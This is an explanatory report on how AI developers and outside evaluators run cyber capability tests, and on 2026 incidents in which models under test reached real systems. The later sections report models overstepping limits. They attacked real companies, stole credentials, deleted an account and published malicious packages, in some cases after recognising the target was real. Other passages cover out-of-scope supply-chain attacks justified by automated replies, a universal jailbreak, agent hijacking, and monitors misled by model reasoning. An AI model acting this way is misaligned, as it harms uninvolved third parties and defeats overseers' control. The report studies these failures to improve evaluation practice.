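# How AI developers and outside evaluators work together on cybersecurity testing, and the case for investigating failures jointly

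## Who tests AI models for cyber capabilities, and why developers use outsiders

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) run these tests before they release a model. They also ask outside security firms, nonprofit research groups and government institutes to run some of the tests. In 2025 two developers tested each other's models.

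The results help developers decide what protections a model needs and whether to release it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that knowing what a model can do allows a company to design suitable protections, which it needs before it can release the model safely. The tests have become harder as models have become more capable. Anthropic began with Cybench, a set of 40 exercises, in February 2025. For Claude Mythos 5, in 2026, it also used CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find new vulnerabilities.

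A release decision sometimes depends on one question. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the core safety question as whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the level the company calls "High" in areas such as biology or cyber. OpenAI needed the answer before release because nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it.

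### What happens in a cyber evaluation

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a dishonest clerk break into a company's payroll database. The evaluator sets up five virtual machines that imitate the office network of a fictional furniture maker, and plants a random string in one row of the payroll database. The prompt contains the clerk's password, the addresses of the five machines, and an instruction to attack only those machines. The model then works alone, scanning the network, reading files, trying passwords, and writing and running code until it submits the string or runs out of time.

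The string is called the flag. The evaluation environment consists of the five machines, the network between them, the story about the furniture maker, and the software that connects the model to all this. The list of addresses is the scope, meaning the systems the model is allowed to attack. Each attempt by a model is a run, and evaluators repeat a task many times because a model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Each run produces a transcript of the reasoning the model wrote out before it acted (its chain of thought), the commands it issued, and the replies it received.

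OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the term "harness" for the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules through which a model acts. The harness can change a test's result, because a model may finish a long attack with a harness that tracks earlier steps and retries failed actions, but never finish it with a simpler one. A developer that relied on the simpler test would underestimate how dangerous its model is.

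A released model should refuse harmful requests, or a filter should block them. Developers protect their public models with safeguards, meaning filters and monitoring that block misuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block work such as writing malware. Cyber evaluators usually receive the model with these filters off or turned down, because the filters may fail, and a developer that had tested only the filtered model would not know how much the model could then help an attacker.

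A model still has its safety training after its filters are switched off. To test it without that training, evaluators need the developer to supply a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. In both cases the test environment has to contain the model, and Anthropic accepts that testing without safeguards is safe only if it does.

### Four kinds of outside evaluator

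In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes and three independent organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, tested its o3 model before release. It gave them early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The list includes two government institutes, a nonprofit and a commercial contractor, but no rival developer.

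The contractor, Pattern Labs, now calls itself Irregular. According to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in 2023, and it works for governments as well as AI developers. The Indian Express reports that it is based in Tel Aviv and has roughly 45 employees. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and claimed annual revenue in the millions. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports a valuation of $450 million and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised on the funding, adds Google DeepMind. So a firm of about 45 people tests models for most of the leading Western developers, and a mistake in one of its test environments can affect several of them at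 once.

Irregular offers many ready-made scenarios based on real attack patterns. It says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, on the new model and at least one older model for comparison. One scenario, similar to the payroll example but more elaborate, tests whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a medium-sized company's production database. The model has to scout the network, find private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. After the tests, Irregular recommends safeguards to the developer.

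METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit of around 35 people. According to Business Standard, Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 as the evaluation arm of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Hacking is only part of its work, which looks more broadly at whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. METR measures what these agents can do, and more recently it has studied whether they might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain that. It also investigates incidents, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it can compare developers in a way that none of them can from the inside.

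The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. OpenAI (2026) describes one such test from July 2026, in which the model had to break through three connected environments to reach a final flag. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber filters. UK AISI also tests the filters. OpenAI reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber material across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

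A government institute may also know things that a company does not. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees particular value in outside assessment of classified subjects, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. The Forum does not say who should do this work, but a government body is the natural candidate. UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which OpenAI also lists among its collaborators.

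Rival developers are the rarest kind of evaluator. In 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes tests of misuse, false statements, resistance to jailbreaks and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), but none of hacking skill. The exchange is therefore more a precedent for rivals letting each other test their models than for cyber evaluation.

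### Why developers use outsiders, and who pays

Anthropic's first reason for using outside partners is that they offer more diverse environments and scenarios than it could build alone. An in-house team gets used to its own ideas about how an attack unfolds, and a model that does badly on tests based on those ideas may do well on someone else's.

Developers also use outsiders for their expertise, which is scarce. Barnes has said that METR has trouble hiring because of a shortage of talent, not money. Business Standard reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and secured commitments of about $71 million within six months. METR and Irregular together employ about 80 people.

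Outside evaluators sometimes lack the resources to run a test themselves. The retraining experiments on gpt-oss needed computing infrastructure that few organisations besides the big developers have, so OpenAI asked its assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final procedure, although reviewers of someone else's experiment see less than testers who design a new one.

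Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, doubts that anyone has enough expertise yet to test these models. She told The Indian Express that even their makers do not fully know what the latest ones can do. In the same article, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's offensive capabilities, says companies like Irregular are necessary but the testers need better safeguards.

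Developers also want independent judgment. OpenAI says it uses outside testers to guard against "self-confirmation", the risk that a company finds what it hoped to find in its own tests, and to help the public trust the results. How far an outsider can provide independent judgment depends partly on money.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models. It says that some decline and that payment never depends on the result. Irregular works commercially and calls the AI developers its customers. METR declines payment for its risk assessments and evaluations. It relies mainly on donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from the developers it assesses. UK AISI is a public body that also helps fund METR, so the two are not entirely independent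 of each other.

A contractor can choose its own methods and still depend on the developer for income. Irregular designs its own scenarios, and a ban on tying payment to results, such as OpenAI's, removes the most obvious incentive to report what the developer would like. But a firm with only a handful of possible clients still has reason to want the next contract. METR has no fee to lose, but it could not evaluate unreleased models if developers stopped giving it access. Of these evaluators, a government institute probably has the least to lose by displeasing a developer, although it too needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Developers may also have some control over what an evaluator can publish, which makes an outside judgment less valuable whether or not the developer pays for it.

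### When a shared test fails

In 2026, models reached real computer systems during evaluations run by Irregular and UK AISI. These incidents raise the question of who should investigate when a test shared by a developer and an evaluator goes wrong.

In a joint investigation, the developer and the evaluator involved in a failure pool their evidence and work out the causes together. In an independent investigation, a body with no part in the failure leads the work and reaches its own conclusions. A developer can use both. Anthropic carried out its first review with Irregular, which also ran its own inquiry. Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to transcripts and employees.

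Investigating a failure jointly helps because neither side holds all the evidence. The evaluator built the environment and knows how it configured the network, while the developer knows how it trained the model and can run it again to see whether it repeats the behavior. Anthropic traced the open internet connection in its own incidents to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", the kind of problem that is hard for either side to reconstruct alone.

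But the two parties to a misunderstanding also have the most to lose from a full account of it, because each has a reputation to protect and they may well want to keep working together. First accounts can be wrong in ways that suit whoever gives them, even if no one means to mislead. Anthropic at first attributed its models' attacks largely to their belief that they were in a simulation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed.

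An independent body does not share those interests, but it starts with almost none of the evidence. According to The Decoder's summary, METR would need, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Few organisations could do the work, and those that can are often already evaluating the same companies' models. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic in September.

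## How an outside cybersecurity test is run, from agreement to published result

An outside cyber evaluation begins with an agreement about which attack to test. It often ends with a few paragraphs in a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. The evaluator does most of the work in between, while the developer decides which version of the model to provide and for how long.

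### Agreeing the threat and building the target

Both parties can help choose the attack. Irregular built its dishonest-employee scenario because its customers and its own analysts had both identified that attack as an important risk.

The parties also have to agree on terms. When OpenAI promised in August 2026 to review its approach to third-party testing, it listed scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test. If the parties leave any term vague, each may assume the other has dealt with it.

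The evaluator then builds the environment. Irregular's engineers invent a company for the scenario and normally check that no real company or website uses its name. In late 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's newest models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and the builders planted no route to the target.

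An evaluator has good reason to keep the details of a test private, even from the developer, because a model trained on the solution can score well without being any better at hacking. OpenAI took the same precaution with one test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), using 19 privately developed programs so that no model could have seen them before. But a developer that doesn't know how the evaluator configured the network can't check the configuration for mistakes.

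### Giving access to the unreleased model

The evaluator doesn't need a copy of the model. Its software sends text to the model and receives text back, so the developer can keep the model on its own machines and keep what it knows about the training to itself. The developer may also go on changing the model after the test. US AISI and UK AISI warned in their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that an updated version could give different results. (US AISI was the forerunner of CAISI.)

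Some evaluators get access to much more than the model. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers would have none of this. With this access, UK AISI could find some failures that an ordinary attacker would struggle to discover.

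Because cyber evaluators usually test a model with its filters off, the test environment has to protect outsiders instead. It must isolate the model from both the evaluator's own systems and everyone else's. In a July 2026 test, UK AISI used virtual machines to separate the models from its other systems but deliberately left the internet open. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that no model tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off area in which it ran, but some acted against real people and organisations.

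Evaluators can't rely on ordinary security monitoring alone to catch this. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of what a model does in a cyber evaluation, because the model is supposed to attack. A useful monitor has to distinguish attacks the task allows from those it doesn't.

### Writing the prompt and running the model

The evaluator writes the prompt, telling the model what to attack and sometimes what to leave alone. In Irregular's dishonest-employee scenario, the prompt named the target company and gave the internal addresses where the model should find it. According to OpenAI, Irregular also told the models they had no internet access. UK AISI's July prompt set out the scope but not how the models could and could not use the open internet.

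For Zero Energy, the institute gave the models a goal and no hints. They started on a machine connected to the network, with no login, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research section.

Mistakes in a prompt can make a test result unreliable. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. A failure under those conditions is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

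Once the prompt is ready, the evaluator's software starts a loop, which US AISI and UK AISI describe in their 2024 report. In each turn, the software sends the model the task, a list of tools, and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes an action. The software turns the proposal into a command, runs it in the sandbox, and adds the output to the record. In the payroll example, the model might list the files on a server in one turn and open one of them in the next. The loop continues until the model reaches the goal or runs out of time.

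Irregular tests an older model alongside the new one as a baseline, which helps show whether a high score comes from a better model or an easy test. Irregular usually completes its thousands of simulations in about 48 to 72 hours.

A 48-hour window would be short for hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took a median of 42.6 hours to solve one such task, Zero Energy. An evaluator can run many attempts at once, but would have almost no time to correct a faulty set-up and start again.

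The evaluator also has to decide how much text a model may process before an attempt ends. UK AISI, working with Irregular, found that evaluators need to set high limits to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, used 73.1 million tokens (short pieces of text) on Zero Energy and cost $168. A low score under a tight limit may be due more to the limit than to the model's ability.

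### Scoring the runs

In a capture-the-flag task, software can check whether the model has submitted the right string. The evaluator still has to choose how to combine the results of many attempts. One common measure is Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten.

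On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The number solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can easily keep trying, while the average matters more if a failed attempt would alert the victim.

A model can also find the flag in a way that the evaluator didn't intend. UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model the institute tested attempted this at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in which a model must turn a known weakness into a working attack, OpenAI uses an AI judge to confirm that the model exploited the intended weakness. This check makes the score a better measure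 of the intended skill, although a real attacker would use a shortcut.

A mistake in the test environment can change what a score means. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But a badly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break in through its outer machines. The scores therefore show what the models can do once inside a company's network, but not whether they could have broken in themselves. The simulated company also had no security staff to respond to an attack.

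### Who keeps the records, and what the public sees

The evaluator holds the record of what happened in its environment. Two outside tests of OpenAI's models went wrong in July 2026, and both times OpenAI learned from the evaluator that its models had gone beyond the test. Even an evaluator with every transcript may miss a problem. Irregular found that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance on how to share transcripts.

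When a model finds a flaw in real software, Irregular reports it to the people responsible for that software. It leaves the technical details out of its public account because others may still be running the vulnerable version.

The developer then summarises the results in its system card. For GPT-6 Astra, readers can compare OpenAI's summary with *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an account by the evaluator, Irregular. The largest of the three sets of tests was FrontierCyber, in which the model attacks real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The smaller Atomic tests each cover a single skill.

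| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Figures in OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved | Both models |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | None |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | None |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | None |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 solved | 0 solved | Both models |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% | GPT-6 Astra, with the size of the increase |
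| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% | GPT-6 Astra only |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | GPT-6 Astra only |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% | GPT-6 Astra only |

OpenAI's figures match Irregular's, and its summary includes the important limit that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But the system card doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion. It also mentions previously unknown browser flaws but leaves out Irregular's explanation that it had turned off a browser's sandbox, and that an attacker would normally need a second flaw to take over the browser completely.

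In Irregular's longer account, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, which seems to be a poor guide to which challenges are hard for these models.

OpenAI wrote that Irregular "reported conducting evaluations in sandboxed environments without public internet access". Readers therefore depend on Irregular's word, relayed by OpenAI, that the tests were isolated.

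### How much of the internet to allow

Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up known weaknesses, so a model tested without internet access may fail at something it could do when used by a criminal. Giving it access creates a risk that it may attack systems belonging to people uninvolved in the test. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, even though it may let a model go beyond the test's boundaries.

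The safest option is a sealed environment. UK AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off, and OpenAI kept ExploitGym offline and prevented the models from installing new software during a run. A sealed test can understate what a model could do with better tools, although the evaluator can reduce this problem by installing the tools the model is likely to need beforehand. Sealing the environment also makes a success easier to interpret, because the model can't have found the answer online. How much realism is lost depends on the task, and the two Astra models evidently didn't need the internet to take over Zero Energy.

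An evaluator can instead simulate the internet, with imitation websites, accounts and people, so that the model can attempt deception without contacting anyone real. Making the simulation realistic enough is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. A model that notices such clues may behave differently from how it would outside the sandbox. It will also succeed more often if the simulated people are easy to fool, which raises its score.

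With filtered access, the model can reach some real services and the evaluator blocks the rest. This preserves much of the realism when a model mainly needs to download tools. But a useful site can also be a target. GitHub, where programmers share code, is an obvious place to get tools, but in July 2026 a model under test tried to plant malicious code there. A filter for such a site has to allow downloading but block posting. The model may also attack the filter itself. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on software similar to some that it uses internally, including three egress proxies, which control what traffic leaves a network. The model found a way to exploit one of the proxies.

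Open access comes closest to the conditions of a real attack. UK AISI used it in July so that its models could work as a capable human attacker would. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the institute had used no network sandboxing. With the filters also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the models attacked real targets. The institute says, in effect, that this configuration was common practice and an acceptable risk with earlier models, but accepts that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

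Open access can also distort the score. In the July test, one model left accounts and instructions online, and models in later runs found and used them. Those later runs therefore didn't meet the Pass@N formula's requirement that attempts be independent.

The effect of internet access on a score is hard to isolate because tests tend to differ in other ways too. OpenAI's own experts gave GPT-6 Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it in a laboratory while it attacked widely used, hardened software. It built working attacks on a browser and on the core of an operating system, then adapted the browser attack to the official release. Irregular's sealed tests had produced no success against fully hardened targets. Web access may have helped in OpenAI's test, but so may the helper agents and the long hours, and the two organisations may define "hardened" slightly differently.

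### Three engagements from 2024 to 2026

The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 is an early example of governments testing a model before its release. US AISI and UK AISI tested the model's abilities in biology, cyber and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. Each ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. For cyber, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of exercises that Anthropic later used too. UK AISI used both public and private tasks to test separately how well the model could find and exploit weaknesses, operate in networks, and plan attacks.

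The institutes first ran the model on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might have held it back. They corrected the prompts and environments, ran the full set, and found a few more bugs when they reviewed the results. They also compared the model with an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Because they had tuned their software mainly for the Claude models, they cautioned that small differences between models might be arbitrary.

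The evaluators gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their methods and most of their results themselves. They didn't tell Anthropic whether to release the model. Their report warns readers not to take the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release.

CAISI's work with OpenAI in July 2025 was a different kind of test, because the AI system was the target. The system, ChatGPT Agent, operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version.

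The team found two new weaknesses that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless. It then combined the weaknesses with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the weaknesses.

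CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day. These details come from OpenAI. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the company's account. The fast repair was possible partly because CAISI had found specific faults in a product, whereas a developer whose model scores high on a hacking test has nothing so definite to fix.

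Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would stay within its limits. It published the results on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. One of Anthropic's models had attempted this against a real project during the institute's July test, so this time the institute simulated everything outside the model. It also switched off OpenAI's cyber filters.

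Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how an attack developed. The institute gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model proposed attacking a target outside the test's scope, studied a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It then invented people to support the change, and the simulated reviewer approved it.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After the institute rewrote the instructions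 to limit the scope to the listed local systems, the model still occasionally completed an attack.

The 29.2% does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The main limitation, according to the institute, is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. That could bias the result either way, because a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can be hurt, or behave better if it thinks someone is watching. The rate depends on skill as well as willingness, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail to finish it. It also depends on how the simulated reviewers respond. In July a real maintainer had spotted the malicious code and refused it.

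In its own tests, by contrast, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, it recorded 34 of the more serious flags for misbehaviour, against 73 for the older model, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Socket concludes that GPT-6 Astra behaved better in the settings that OpenAI tested, which doesn't establish that it will respect scope everywhere. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better in everyday programming but worse when it has a hard target to attack and no filters to stop it. OpenAI's coding tasks would not have revealed the worse behaviour.

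## How models under test reached real systems in 2026

By the end of July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations that Irregular ran. Each developer has confirmed at least one case. The test environments had internet access when they should not have. That July, models also acted against real people and organisations during a test at UK AISI, where the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access.

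### How one test went wrong

Several mistakes combined in the test of Claude Opus 4.7. The model had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of one user. Anthropic told it in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic (2026), the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name, which it could reach because it did have internet access. It attacked the real company until it lost access, and no one was monitoring the run live.

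Anthropic or Irregular could have interrupted this sequence at several points, starting with the prompt. The statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the environment, and this false statement gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still apply when the environment is misconfigured.

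Irregular built the environment, so it was in the best position to notice the open connection, but Anthropic could also have tested the isolation or asked for evidence of it. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the connection, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. The routes differed between models. Opus 4.7's environment had a direct connection. Claude Mythos 5 got access through credentials it found inside the exercise. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went through the machines they were attacking, which had their own internet access. Checking only the machine where a model started could have missed some of these routes.

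The instructions also did not set a scope. They gave the target's location, and Irregular points out that nothing told the model to attack the real domain. Anthropic says that none of its prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. Either company could have added a sentence ruling out all other systems. In July, Anthropic thought such a sentence would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Its later experiments had mixed results. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone when a message prohibited access, but Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder of the scope once it had taken a few more actions.

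Irregular chose the company name. Its usual check missed the real company, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight". It adds that the real domain was not widely known and that new domains appear all the time. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that these are three different explanations and only one can be the cause in this case. He argues that continuously rechecking names, one of Irregular's remedies, directly addresses only domains that became relevant after the test was designed. A developer that read the instructions could also have searched for the name.

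Only one of Anthropic's four incidents involved the shared name. A more common problem was a target that had been shut down or could not be reached. Irregular's environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was already using. The model identified the task as no longer possible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it.

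Ending a run when its target disappears would have been a simple precaution, as would giving the model a working way to quit. Anthropic later replayed the internal model's transcript from the point where the target went down, but told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model abandoned the task within four turns every time.

Live monitoring could have caught what the other precautions missed. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. Irregular held the network logs, and Anthropic could have watched the model's requests as they arrived. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its spring efforts to improve security had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

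In Anthropic's own tests, its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. But one of its after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about 50%.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Irregular made the mistakes with the network and the name, but Anthropic had at least as many opportunities to stop those mistakes from causing harm.

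### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. They involved seven runs in total, all in environments that Irregular had built.

| Model | Runs | Harm | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained control of a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | No. The run ended when the model had used its full allowance of tokens |
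| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a live database; in at least one run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | No. The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's system, downloaded files and installed a program for controlling it remotely | Yes, after it recognised that the company was real |

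The fourth incident took place in January 2026, before the three in the July report, which went back only to April. Some of Irregular's environments therefore had internet access for about six months before anyone noticed. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times but still went on to attack a system unrelated to the test. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the others, partly because of the model's attempts to stop.

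Anthropic judged in July that Opus 4.7 had done the most damage. The model attacked the same company in all four runs, and each time it recognised that the company was real but carried on. The company's database held several hundred rows of real data. The July report mentioned stolen credentials and access to the database, but not the deleted account, which appeared in the September report. The model also found accounts in the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left there. Models may therefore have attacked the company several times, each taking it for a fictional target.

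By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The model spent most of the session trying to open an account there. It looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one, then found a free email service that PyPI would accept. PyPI removed the uploaded code in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that install new software to check it for malicious code. This limited the harm, but the model had no control over who would install its code. One of the companies leaked its own credentials during the check, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

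Only the internal research model stopped. It had scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broken into one company's system before it recognised that the company was real. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better in this situation. But the model seldom stopped at the same point in Anthropic's later replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

The July review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, from training and other tests as well as cyber evaluations, and found no further case of similar severity. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

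### What OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed

In an account published on 4 August, OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident in which "a testing-environment misconfiguration allowed models to access the public internet". As in the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. An OpenAI model broke into the real website through what appeared to be a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way. OpenAI doesn't name the model or say how many runs were involved, when they took place or whether the model stopped.

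Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after the technology publication The Information had reported it. In a CNN report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability", much as other companies' models had done. Meta didn't name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this case also involved a fictional company whose name matched a real website.

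As Meta describes it, the error was its contractor's. A member of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Meta with questions about the company's own sandboxing, its real-time detection and how it decides to authorise tests with reduced guardrails. Those questions are reasonable whoever misconfigured the network, because a developer decides which version of its model leaves its control and under what conditions.

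Google confirmed on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of them had the same name as the fictional target, and that the model guessed a password to get in. When the model searched the web for the name, it found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them to enter more systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the model reportedly retrieved no information from any of these systems.

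Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model believed the three websites were within the scope of the test. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes her as saying Google had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with its "training partner" on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes". Google said the behaviour was not misalignment because the model had stopped in all three cases and caused no harm.

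According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it did not announce the incidents itself because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, since by Google's own account the model stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google said anything in public.

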